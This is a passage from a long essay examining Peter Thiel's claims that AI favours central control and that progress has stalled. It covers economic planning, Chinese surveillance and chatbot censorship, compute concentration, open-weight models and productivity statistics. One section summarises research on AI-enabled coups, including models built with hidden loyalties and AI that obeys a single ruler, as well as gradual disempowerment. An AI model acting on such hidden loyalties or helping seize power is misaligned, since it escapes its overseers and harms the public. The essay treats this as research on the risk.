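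Shalizi, replying to an earlier paper of Cockshott's that used the same kind of calculation, did not dispute its speed. Mathematicians have had such methods since the early nineteenth century. He objected that they solve a different problem from choosing the best plan. In the tractor economy, the calculation would confirm that 40 tractors and 20 ploughs need 100 steel and 80 labour, but not that this is a better plan than 30 tractors and 25 ploughs. Somebody has to decide on the list of goods, and one recipe for each, before the calculation can be done.

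The choice of recipe is a bigger gap than it looks, because a planner can't just tell every factory to use the most efficient method. Which method is most efficient depends on prices that come out of the full calculation. Suppose the old way of making a tractor takes 2 units of steel and 1 of labour, and a new way takes 1 of steel and 2.5 of labour. At shadow prices of 2 for steel and 1 for labour, the new way costs 4.5 and the old way 5. If steel were worth 1 and labour 2, the new way would cost 6 and the old way 4. Shalizi concluded that the adding-up is one step, which a planner would have to repeat many times to reach a plan. He acknowledged that Cockshott's later papers set out the optimisation problem properly, though without discussing how hard it is.

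Cockshott and Cottrell make the good point that if no computer could find the perfect balance of a textbook economy, then millions of people buying and selling couldn't either, since they are in effect a large, slow computer. So the difficulty of finding that balance is no argument for markets, which don't find it. Hayek never said they did, and praised them only for getting a reasonable result from very little information.

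Their own scheme also keeps a market. It sets its targets from what consumers buy in shops, an idea they take from Lange. Cottrell says that nearly all socialist theorists, and every socialist state that has existed, used some kind of market for consumer goods. Their plan would replace the trade between firms, a smaller aim than controlling "an entire economy", as Thiel put it.

Shalizi thought a planned economy might end up bringing back trade between firms. The obvious way to speed up the calculation of an enormous plan is to split it into largely independent parts and give each to a separate computer. But every part of an economy competes for the same labour and energy, so the computers would have to coordinate, for example by charging each other for what they use, and each would then look much like a firm.

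### The linear programming result of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a batch of mathematical papers by one of its AI models. One of them gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which solves the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of open questions (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Linear programming is the mathematics of planning, so this looks at first like the kind of advance Thiel had in mind.

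The result concerns how the number of steps depends on the length of the numbers in the problem. The ellipsoid method of the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan could already solve any linear programme in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. But that size included the length of the numbers. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that if the data take more digits to write down, the older method may need more arithmetic operations, as well as longer ones. In the tractor economy, a recipe of 2.0000000001 units of steel in place of 2 would raise the limit on the number of operations. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, that limit depends only on the number of products and constraints.

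This settles an important question in mathematics, but long numbers were never much of a problem for planning. A steel mill reports its output to three or four digits, and the tenth decimal place of a recipe doesn't matter when the factory's scales are off by 1 per cent. "Polynomial" also covers both algorithms whose work grows as n^3.5 and algorithms whose work grows as n^20, which would be useless for 12 billion quantities. Proving that a method is polynomial doesn't make it faster on a real problem than the software that planners and airlines already have.

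The companion paper illustrates how far such theorems can be from practice. The possible plans for the tractor economy form a flat shape with four corners, and the best plan is at one of them. The simplex method, the oldest algorithm for linear programming, moves from corner to corner along the edges until no neighbouring corner is better. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that the shortest path between any two corners is never enormously long, even for shapes with thousands of dimensions, is false. The mathematician Gil Kalai, who ran a public collaboration on the question in 2010, welcomed the disproof as major progress in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). But the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to Huiberts, and working simplex programs use tricks that take them off the exact corners anyway, so the disproof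 will not affect companies that schedule lorries with the method.

Even if a later algorithm let a computer solve a plan of any size instantly, the head of the tractor works would still report 2.5 units of steel.

### Where AI helps and where it doesn't

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, has made the best-known case against AI planning. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he accepts that AI will help public policy in important ways, but thinks simple rules such as voluntary exchange will remain the foundation of policy. He calls "digital socialism" as much a chimera as the older kind. In *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?* (2021), he describes three barriers to making rules with machine learning, each more serious than the last: the availability of data, the Lucas critique, and people's incentives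 when a planner asks them for information.

AI has lowered the data barrier to planning more than the other barriers. Hayek's example of knowledge that no central planner could hold was shippers' knowledge of half-empty vessels, which Cockshott and Cottrell call out of date. Airlines put their empty seats into computerised booking systems decades ago, and anyone can now look them up. Cockshott and Cottrell also say that nobody knows which parts go into an Airbus A340, because the list is too long for a person and exists only in a database. Language models can also use knowledge that people have written down untidily, in emails, maintenance logs and complaints, which older software could not use. The defenders of planning are right on this point, and Hayek's examples are out of date.

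Written records still leave out a lot. Cockshott and Cottrell concede in a footnote that a firm's spreadsheet can show that a favourable ratio of inputs to outputs is possible without showing how to achieve it. A log also records only what a factory did, while a planner needs to know what it could do if the crew worked differently or the foreman moved two machines. An AI system could guess from similar factories, and some guesses would be good. But the people who could correct the bad guesses would have a reason to mislead the planner, because their targets would depend on the answer.

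The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in past data can break down once a government acts on them, because people change their behaviour in response. For example, a model might learn from years of market records that shops order extra coats when they expect a cold winter. If a planner then allotted coats in proportion to orders, shopkeepers would start ordering extra every year to get a larger share, and their orders would no longer show whether they expected a cold winter. More data from before the change wouldn't help, because the model would have to predict how people will react to the model itself, and they can keep adapting as it learns.

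Fernández-Villaverde ranks incentives as the most serious barrier, and the tractor example shows why. The head of the works lied about steel because he got it for free and would have suffered if he ran out. In a market, he would have had to pay 30 for the 15 units in his shed, at the shadow price of 2. His lie reduced output by the same amount, from 280 to 250. When people pay for what they use, the person who causes a loss bears it, and no one needs to find out whether they were honest. Shalizi, who is no enthusiast for markets, says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with people who lie to planners.

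AI could make it harder for factory managers to lie to planners about some things. A sensor on the production line can weigh the steel, and software can compare a thousand factories and pick out the one that uses too much. Soviet planners would have found this valuable, and it connects the planning argument to surveillance, which Thiel talks about more often. But saving steel this way depends on knowing what each factory is capable of, and a manager who fears a higher target can hold back production so that the sensors never record what the factory can do. A planner could also charge factories for their steel and reward managers for their surplus, but that would bring back most of a market.

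Fernández-Villaverde argues that some knowledge comes into being only through trade, so a planner can't collect it beforehand. For example, neither a railway nor most of its passengers know what people would pay for a seat on a night train that has never run. Somebody has to run the train and sell tickets to find out. An AI system could estimate the answer from buses and daytime trains, as an entrepreneur would, and might well estimate it better, but it would still be one forecast. In a market, several people can back different forecasts with their own money, and those who are wrong have to stop. A planner could run experiments too, but would need to keep funding ideas that the planner's own model had rated as bad.

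### Who sets the values?

The values of 5 for the tractor and 4 for the plough were made up for the example. In a real plan, somebody has to supply such a figure, or something equivalent, for every good in every place. Kantorovich avoided this by assuming a fixed assortment, such as three nappies to every towel, and asking how to make as much of it as possible. As Shalizi says, the planners then have to choose the assortment.

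He doubts that anyone could choose the full set of values well. A single planner would have to make up most of the numbers. Citizens could vote on a summary, but officials would then fill in millions of details, which also involve values. A dictator has no more real preferences about light-blue cotton sheets than anyone else, and would have to delegate. If Thiel's communist state only wanted as much military output as possible, planning would be easier, because a few priorities could override the rest. It would need the full set of values only if it also wanted to keep its people content.

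AI could estimate the missing values from what people do. A model with enough sales records can predict how many households would give up a towel for three nappies. But those records show people spending the money they have, so the estimates give more weight to the rich. Shalizi's main complaint against markets is that they have the same bias, because they respond to "effective demand", meaning demand with money behind it. A planner who copies the market's values reproduces its inequality, and changing those values is a political decision that data can't settle. The planner also needs to learn what people dislike about the plan once they are living under it. Shalizi couldn't think of anything that gives this feedback as well as the market does, though he thought it worth looking for an alternative.

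### Planning inside firms

Planning already works well on a smaller scale. In large companies, managers rather than internal auctions decide which plant makes what, often with linear programming. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking at Earth through a telescope that showed organisations in green and market transactions in red, and seeing mostly green. A company can plan because it has a clear goal, profit, and buys and sells at prices it didn't have to invent. A tractor maker knows what a tractor is worth from what farmers pay.

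AI probably matters most where decisions depend on local knowledge. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can move decisions to the centre of firms by recording that knowledge. A dispatcher, for example, knows which drivers are reliable and which customers will accept a late delivery. Head office has had to leave decisions about deliveries to her because nobody else knew these things. If a model learns from several years of her messages and decisions, head office can decide for itself, and she has less bargaining power. Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot gets weaker as more of what that person knows is recorded.

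This is centralisation, but it doesn't need a central planner for the whole economy. A firm can grow and plan more of its own activity while still using outside prices to judge whether its plans were any good. If firms grew until only one was left, those prices would disappear and Mises's problem would return, even if the firm were private. Well short of that point, a planned economy could consist of very large companies that trade with each other and with the public. As Shalizi noted of his own firm-like units, these companies could belong to shareholders, their workers or the state.

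## Does AI concentrate power?

Thiel also calls AI communist on the grounds that it lets governments watch people closely, that it favours big organisations, and that the Chinese Communist Party prefers it to crypto. These claims are about things that already exist, so they can be tested against more evidence than the idea that a computer could plan an economy.

### Face recognition and protest in China

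Economists have tested the surveillance claim on Chinese records. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database of world news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest (protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts) between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 in which the police or other security bodies bought from companies that make face-recognition software. In one, from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

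Police bought more of this software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly risen beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest. Something else, such as fast growth, might still have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a check. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local thunder, rain and visibility helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too, and the weather has no obvious effect of its own on what the police buy months later. When they counted only the unrest predicted by the weather, the rise in purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

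It is harder to tell whether the software reduces protest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Places with a lot of face recognition may well have a lot of protest too. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared prefectures whose police already owned plenty of the software with those whose police owned little, at times when the weather favoured protest. An extra standard deviation of the software reduced the weather's effect on protest by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

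This finding is weaker than the one about purchases. The police chose how much software to buy, unlike the weather, and the places that bought most may differ in ways that no check picked up. In two of the four versions of the calculation, the effect is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. The data also cover only unrest that reached the news. Beraja and colleagues found very similar numbers in other sources, including Radio Free Asia, but police who can identify protesters can also identify people who talk to reporters, so some unrest may have gone unreported.

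The software companies gained too. Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6 per cent. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers, perhaps because a police contract provides money and many faces to train software on. Firms with these contracts were also three times as likely to start exporting, though few Chinese face-recognition firms export. The researchers found 176 export deals among 7,837 companies.

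Beraja and colleagues call this arrangement an "AI-tocracy", in which an authoritarian state's purchases improve the technology and the technology helps to protect the state. They say in a footnote that they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Even so, their findings are better evidence for the surveillance claim than any Thiel has offered. They give much less support for calling AI "communist", since Beraja and colleagues see a similar pattern in the chemical industry of imperial Germany and mention that American military research led to the internet. Their data come only from China, so they can't show what the same software does where courts limit its use.

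### Why the Party tests chatbots

Thiel also argues that the Party loves AI because AI suits central control. That may be true of face recognition, but the Party treats language models as a threat as well as an asset. Woo (2025) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *China is worried AI threatens party rule* that the government considers AI crucial to China's economy and army but fears it could destabilise society.

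China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, therefore tests whether models "embody core socialist values", as Euronews (2024) reported. Officials ask a model about political topics and President Xi Jinping. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, they also inspect its training data, and an employee of one company in Hangzhou said the tests took months of trial and error. Developers must compile thousands of sensitive keywords and questions. A model may decline no more than 5 per cent of the test questions, according to 80 Level's *China to restrict AI chatbots if they aren't socialist enough*, so it can't pass by refusing everything political. Censors can't read a chatbot's answers in advance, as they can a newspaper, so the developer has to train the model to give acceptable ones.

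The rules now also cover chatbots that imitate people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba were removing user-created characters from their chatbots before new rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July. An early draft, as Scientific American described it, included ordinary consumer protection, such as requiring companies to remind users every two hours that they were talking to an AI, but it also required humanlike AI to uphold core socialist values.

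The Chinese Communist Party seems to be getting the answers it wants from chatbots. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The chatbots refused to answer or gave the official line, and asking in English, French or Japanese made almost no difference.

The rules count against Thiel's argument, because the Party would not need thousands of forbidden questions if language models naturally served central power. But they also show how a government can make a model do so. Once a developer has trained a chatbot to satisfy the regulator, everyone who uses it gets answers the regulator accepts, in conversations the company can record. Whether this control lasts depends partly on whether people can get other models.

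### Google, the Pentagon and Beijing

Thiel made a different argument about AI and China in the summer of 2019. In July he called Google "treasonous" and wanted the FBI and the CIA to investigate it, according to Su (2019), *The question of 'patriotism' in U.S.-China tech collaboration*. On 1 August he wrote in the New York Times that AI was a military technology and that generals would be the first to use it (Thiel 2019, *Good for Google, Bad for America*). He told readers to forget the science fiction and think of computer vision and data analysis, which give an army better intelligence. Google had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2017. A year later, after an employee revolt, it announced that it would abandon Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon. Thiel called this combination "shocking" and said "naïve" was perhaps the most charitable word for it.

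Thiel gave no evidence that Google's Beijing laboratory had helped the Chinese army. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, said that he and President Trump had met Google's chief executive and found no sign of it. In the essay Thiel relied on a weaker and more plausible point from the former defence secretary Ash Carter, that a company working in China can't know whether its work will end up with the military. He then overstated it by writing that the Party's constitution "mandates" sharing all research done in China with the army. Since 2017 the constitution has listed military-civil fusion among the country's strategies, but it doesn't require this sharing.

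The essay is hard to reconcile with the slogan about communism. In it, Thiel calls AI a "dual use" technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, and complains about people who imagine a single "monolithic" AI. He wants Google to help the American government get powerful AI, and he worries that China's government might have it too. Less than three months later, he told the COSM conference that AI itself was communist. If AI strengthens whichever state holds it, giving it to the Pentagon would help America against China but would also increase central power at home. Thiel fears both China and central power, but he expresses only the fear of China in the essay.

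### How decentralised is crypto?

Thiel was right that the Party dislikes crypto. In 2021 China expelled its bitcoin miners, the companies whose computers process payments in return for new coins. That September the People's Bank of China declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. Mind Matters adds, in a note to *Peter Thiel*, its transcript of his COSM talk, that China was also moving towards a digital currency that would let the government monitor every payment.

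China's ban on bitcoin mining worked only partly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country's share of mining fell from nearly half in the spring of 2021 to close to zero that summer, then rose to about a fifth by the start of 2022. Many miners had apparently carried on in secret, which supports Thiel's view that crypto is hard for governments to suppress.

But a small number of people own much of the bitcoin in existence. The economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar estimated in 2021 that 10,000 investors held about 5 million bitcoins, more than a quarter of the total, and that about 50 miners controlled close to half of all mining capacity. Concentrated mining is the more serious problem, because miners who together controlled most of the capacity could block payments, while a rich investor can move the price but can't take or freeze anyone else's coins.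 Many ordinary owners also leave their coins with an exchange, which keeps the secret keys for them and has to obey court orders, as a bank does.

### Training is expensive and copying is cheap

Thiel's claim that AI rewards scale is easiest to check for language models. To train a large one, a company runs tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each chip works on part of the data, and the chips constantly exchange results to update a shared set of parameters. This requires very fast connections, which is one reason companies put so many chips in one place. More compute makes a model better at predicting text, and the improvement is regular enough for companies to plan their spending around it. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Companies also need chips to test new ideas and serve customers, so a company with more chips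 can earn more, which helps pay for an even larger set.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, at about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world leader, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If AI suited communist governments best, China might be expected to lead, since it has abundant energy and its authorities could clear whole villages to make room for data centres at Horinger.

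Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre mostly from satellite photographs. They measured the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, which removes the chips' heat, to estimate how much power the chips could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. In August 2024 the world's largest AI data centre was about the size Horinger is now, so Huawei's site is roughly two years behind. It should reach 141,000 early in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

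Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. American export controls explain much of this gap, because they limit the chips Huawei can make. Computing power is therefore concentrated, but mainly among American private companies that compete with one another. Since 2024, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which built its site with Anthropic, have each held the record for the largest data center at some point.

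A finished model, by contrast, is a file. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can copy in a little over two hours. Running it takes several specialised chips, which a company or university can manage but most households can't. A 27-billion-parameter model can run on one good graphics card if the owner stores its parameters less precisely. Alibaba released an open-weight model of that size, Qwen3.8-27B, in August 2026. It gained popularity faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, the main online library of open models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Developers have built more than 170,000 further models from the Qwen family.

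Open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored models on a combined index of tests and counted the days since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has neither closed nor steadily widened. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months, judged by the length of the tasks models can finish.

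Open models are also often much cheaper. In one web-design test that 凤凰网 describes, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at less than a tenth of the price.

Companies in communist-ruled China are giving away strong models that anyone abroad can run privately, while the leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers. This makes it hard to equate AI with central control as simply as Thiel does. People with the weights can also remove the Party's censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Inside China, however, Chinese companies' chatbots still have to pass the regulator's tests.

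Open weights don't remove the advantage of scale, though. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that companies have built but not released, and a three-month lag matters more when models improve quickly. Users also depend on companies continuing to publish weights. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for the training data, so people can adapt these models but can't rebuild them.

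Governments can also interfere. Mozilla says that in 2026 Washington considered banning open models and decided against it. Chinese developers have relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes American moves in November 2026 to block all three and suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months.

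Scale therefore gives the largest companies a lead of a few months, which they have to keep renewing. Only a few firms sell the best models, but buyers who can use one that is a few months old have plenty of choice.

### Private power and the word "communist"

Some critics agree that AI concentrates power but, unlike Thiel, think it does so because a small group decides what to build. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the direction of technology is a choice. Factory machines in early industrial Britain raised output for decades while most workers gained little. Wages caught up only when new kinds of machine created jobs and workers had won the vote and the right to form unions. Acemoglu and Johnson think AI is going the same way because the companies that direct it prefer to automate work and collect data about workers and customers.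 The two economists would rather see tools that let a nurse or an electrician do more.

Thiel also accepts that people decide how to use a technology, but he thinks AI tends to centralise power whoever uses it. Open-weight models are some evidence for Acemoglu and Johnson's view, since an owner can spread control of the same kind of program more widely by choosing to publish it. The cost of training is evidence for Thiel's view, because the tens of thousands of chips required are expensive whatever product a company chooses to build.

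The economist Glen Weyl founded RadicalxChange, a movement that designs new forms of democracy and markets. His *Sovereign Nonsense* (2022) reviews *The Sovereign Individual*, for which Thiel wrote a preface. Weyl credits the preface with admitting that the book has a political agenda, but objects to a future with only AI and crypto to choose from. He prefers the digital democracy that Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, was developing, in which citizens use the internet to make decisions together. Like Thiel, Weyl thinks AI might centralise power, and he faults the book for never considering this.

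Gane and Burrows think that Thiel's contrast between AI and crypto works "less as analysis than as provocation". They argue that Thiel and his allies really aim to free power from democratic accountability, and are happy to use the state to do it. In their account, the companies win government contracts and install systems that officials come to depend on before voters have had a say. Gane and Burrows admit that they trace shared ideas and don't show that the ideas caused any contract. But this dependence doesn't require a conspiracy, since any government that runs its hospitals on one supplier's software will find it hard to switch.

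### The charge against Palantir

Palantir is the critics' main example. Gane and Burrows cite its contract with Britain's National Health Service, which began at £330 million and may reach £500 million, and its $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS, a system for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that deports migrants. Weyl points out that Thiel made most of his fortune from a state surveillance company, Palantir, and a centralised network, Facebook, although he admires a book that disdains both kinds of business. In 2019 Gizmodo answered Thiel's essay about Google by citing emails about ICE workplace raids, and noted that Palantir had tried to distance itself from ICE's enforcement work. Palantir also took over work on Project Maven after Google left.

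Palantir consistently answers that it is a software company, that it doesn't collect or sell personal data, and that its customers own their data and decide what to do with it. It also says that its software protects civil liberties, because an administrator can limit which records each official sees and the system logs every search. In the prospectus for its 2020 stock-market listing, it stated that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party. Thiel similarly defends AI for the Pentagon by arguing that democracies need these tools because their enemies have them.

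Palantir's answer addresses the accusation that the company itself spies on people, but not the accusation that its software makes governments much better at watching them. The Chinese evidence is relevant to the second accusation, because cameras without software had no effect on unrest there. Records become powerful when someone can search and connect them, and Palantir sells software that does this, whoever owns the data. Its logs could help expose abuse, but only if a court or an inspector outside the agency reads them and can punish any abuse they find.

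### Seizing power with few helpers

AI researchers worry about a concentration of power that involves no ideology. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought start from the fact that anyone who seizes power needs many people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader might not need the consent of soldiers and officials if AI systems could do their work.

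Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a small group could use AI to stage a coup. A head of state might replace staff with AI that obeys only him. A developer might build a hidden loyalty into models that the army then buys, or a single company might have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at hacking and military planning. They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have the strongest systems to itself.

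Nobody has attempted such a coup, but the Chinese data offer weak evidence of the mechanism. A year after police departments bought face recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks. Beraja and colleagues think the software replaced some patrol officers. A state that needs fewer police to control a crowd needs fewer who are willing to do it, though China still employs a great many.

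Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Governments take some notice of citizens because they depend on their taxes, work and military service, and companies depend on workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have less reason to listen to people, even if every step towards that point seemed sensible. Similarly, many governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their people. The argument's weak point is that citizens who still have the vote could tax the owners of AI and share the money, as Norway does with its oil, long before their work lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same process would weaken elections too, as AI came to shape what people read and believe.

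Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares Thiel's worry that AI will centralise power. To counter this, he argues in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack and that work without a central authority. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease, encryption, and software whose security can be proved mathematically. He treats crypto as one of many defensive tools, whereas Thiel sees it as the natural opposite of AI.

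His test is hard to apply to AI itself. A model that finds flaws in software helps a hospital repair its systems and a criminal break into them. Both can use the model if the developer publishes the weights, but if the weights are kept secret, the developer decides who may use it.

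## Has progress in the physical world slowed?

The stagnation thesis is older than Thiel's slogan about AI and easier to test, because it concerns what has happened since about 1970. People can agree on whether progress slowed even if some blame regulation and others think the easy discoveries ran out. Thiel's evidence ranges from the speed of airliners to the pay of American workers, and varies a good deal in quality.

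### Airliners, oil and grain

Thiel's favourite example is the speed of travel. In the 2011 essay, he wrote that it had risen for centuries until airlines retired Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in 2003, and that airport security had made journeys slower still. Bruce Gibney, Thiel's partner at Founders Fund, added in the firm's manifesto from the same year, *What happened to the future?*, that crossing the Atlantic was taking longer for the first time since the Industrial Revolution.

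Concorde is a poor yardstick, though, because it carried only about a hundred people at a time, at fares few could afford. Modica (2017), in *Productivity and progress*, a book review for the American Bureau of Labor Statistics, points out that ordinary long-distance travel has not become any faster since the first modern passenger jets of the 1950s. For most passengers, speeds stopped rising more than ten years before 1970, while the American economy was growing fast. Airliner speed is therefore not a reliable sign of whether technology as a whole has stalled.

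Thiel's evidence on energy was mostly the price of oil. In 2011 oil cost more, after inflation, than in the crisis of 1979–80, and the next year he compared $2 a barrel in 1973 with more than $100. American prices overall rose about fivefold between 1973 and 2012, so the real increase was closer to tenfold than fiftyfold. But oil prices are an erratic guide to the state of technology, because they also depend on wars, the exporting countries' cartel and Chinese demand. They more than halved between mid-2014 and early 2015, after American drillers had learned to extract oil from shale.

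Thiel measured progress in farming by grain yields. According to his 2011 essay, quoted in Ngo and Nixon's collection of his remarks, yields rose by 126 per cent between 1950 and 1980 but by only 47 per cent since then, so annual growth fell from about 2.8 per cent to 1.3. But if a field gave 100 sacks in 1950, these figures mean it gave 226 in 1980 and 332 in 2010. It gained 126 sacks in the first thirty years and nearly as many, 106, in the next thirty, on a larger base. Percentage growth matters more for feeding a growing population, but the number of sacks added is a better measure of what plant breeders and farmers achieved.

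### Life expectancy and pay

Thiel's 2011 essay gave the life expectancy of American men as 67.1 years in 1970, 71.8 in 1990 and 75.6 in 2010. The gain shrank from 4.7 years in the first two decades to 3.8 in the next two, but both were far larger than the gain in the twenty years before 1970, when the official figure rose by only about 1.5 years, from 65.6. By this measure, progress was faster during the supposed stagnation than before it.

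In 2026 Thiel made the safer claim, to The Harvard Salient, that life expectancy was rising more slowly than it had earlier in the twentieth century. Americans born in 1870 could expect to live to 45 and those born in 1970 to 72, according to *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), an article by Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. Much of the gain came from preventing infant deaths. In 1890, 22 per cent of American infants died, and in the later twentieth century fewer than 1 per cent did, so infant mortality cannot fall by that much again.

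Other rich countries are a useful check, because a new drug or scanner reaches Berlin as well as Boston. These are the average life expectancies at birth that Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, compares:

| Year | Japan | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| 1980 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| 2000 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
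| 2015 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 78.7 |

American gains in life expectancy slowed from 1.7 years a decade to 1.4, but Western Europe's rose from 2.0 to 2.5. Japan's gains also slowed, but they had been extraordinarily fast, and its life expectancy reached the highest level of the three. If medical progress had slowed, Western Europe's gains should have slowed too. Gordon links part of the American shortfall to deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide among less educated white people, a terrible social failure rather than a technological one.

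Thiel said in 2012 that median American wages had stagnated since 1973 after rising sixfold in the previous forty years. The sixfold rise is hard to believe. Gordon puts growth in output per person between 1920 and 1970 at 2.46 per cent a year, which would multiply output per person by about 2.6 in forty years. Even from 1932, near the bottom of the Great Depression, output per person rose only about fourfold.

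Whether incomes have stagnated since then depends on how economists count them. Gordon gives several estimates of income growth for the bottom 90 per cent of Americans between 1970 and 2014. The lowest, based on incomes households report for tax, is a fall of 0.12 per cent a year, or 5 per cent in all. The highest, which counts each adult separately and includes government benefits, is a rise of 0.97 per cent a year, or 53 per cent in all. Output per hour roughly doubled over the same years, so even by the highest estimate most people's incomes grew much more slowly than output. New technology can't explain that gap, because the gap concerns who received the gains.

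The same problem affects Thiel's point that young people expect to do worse than their parents. Their fear is reasonable. Raj Chetty and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 90 per cent of Americans born in 1940 earned more at 30 than their parents had, against about half of those born in the 1980s. But they calculated that if the economy had only grown as fast as it did when the 1940 generation was young, the recent figure would have risen just to 62 per cent. If the actual growth had instead been shared as widely as it was in that generation, the figure would have risen to 80 per cent.

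Thiel has never claimed that progress stopped altogether. In 2011 he wrote that innovation in medicine "has not stalled completely". In an interview with the Hoover Institution around 2022, he called the computer and internet revolution "the one big exception" and the mRNA vaccine an impressive breakthrough. One good invention therefore doesn't refute him, because the question is how much all the improvements add up to. He proposes using economic figures to assess this. In a passage of the 2011 essay quoted in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, he argues that economic growth is easier to quantify than technology, and so provides "indirect but important clues" about it.

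### How economists measure technical progress

Economists find the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by subtracting from output growth what extra capital and labour contributed:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. The shares work as weights if firms pay for each input roughly what it adds to output. When an input that earns a third of income grows by 1 per cent, output then grows by a third of a per cent. Firms with market power pay workers less than they add to output, so the weights are approximate.

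If output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and the capital share is one third, then capital explains 1 point of the growth (⅓ × 3) and labour about 0.67 (⅔ × 1), which leaves TFP growth of about 1.33 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the output of American businesses outside farming grew by 2.6 per cent, capital by 2.7 and labour, adjusted for skill, by 1.1. Capital and labour together grew by 1.7 per cent, which implies a weight on capital of a little over a third. Subtracting 1.7 from 2.6 gives 0.9, but the Bureau put TFP growth at 0.8 per cent because of rounding.

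TFP is a remainder, so errors in the other numbers carry over into it. If statisticians had missed half a percentage point of output growth in the first example, true TFP growth would be 1.83 per cent, more than a third higher. The Bureau also lists influences on TFP that have little to do with inventions, such as economies of scale and resources moving from one use to another.

### Gordon's figures and Cowen's

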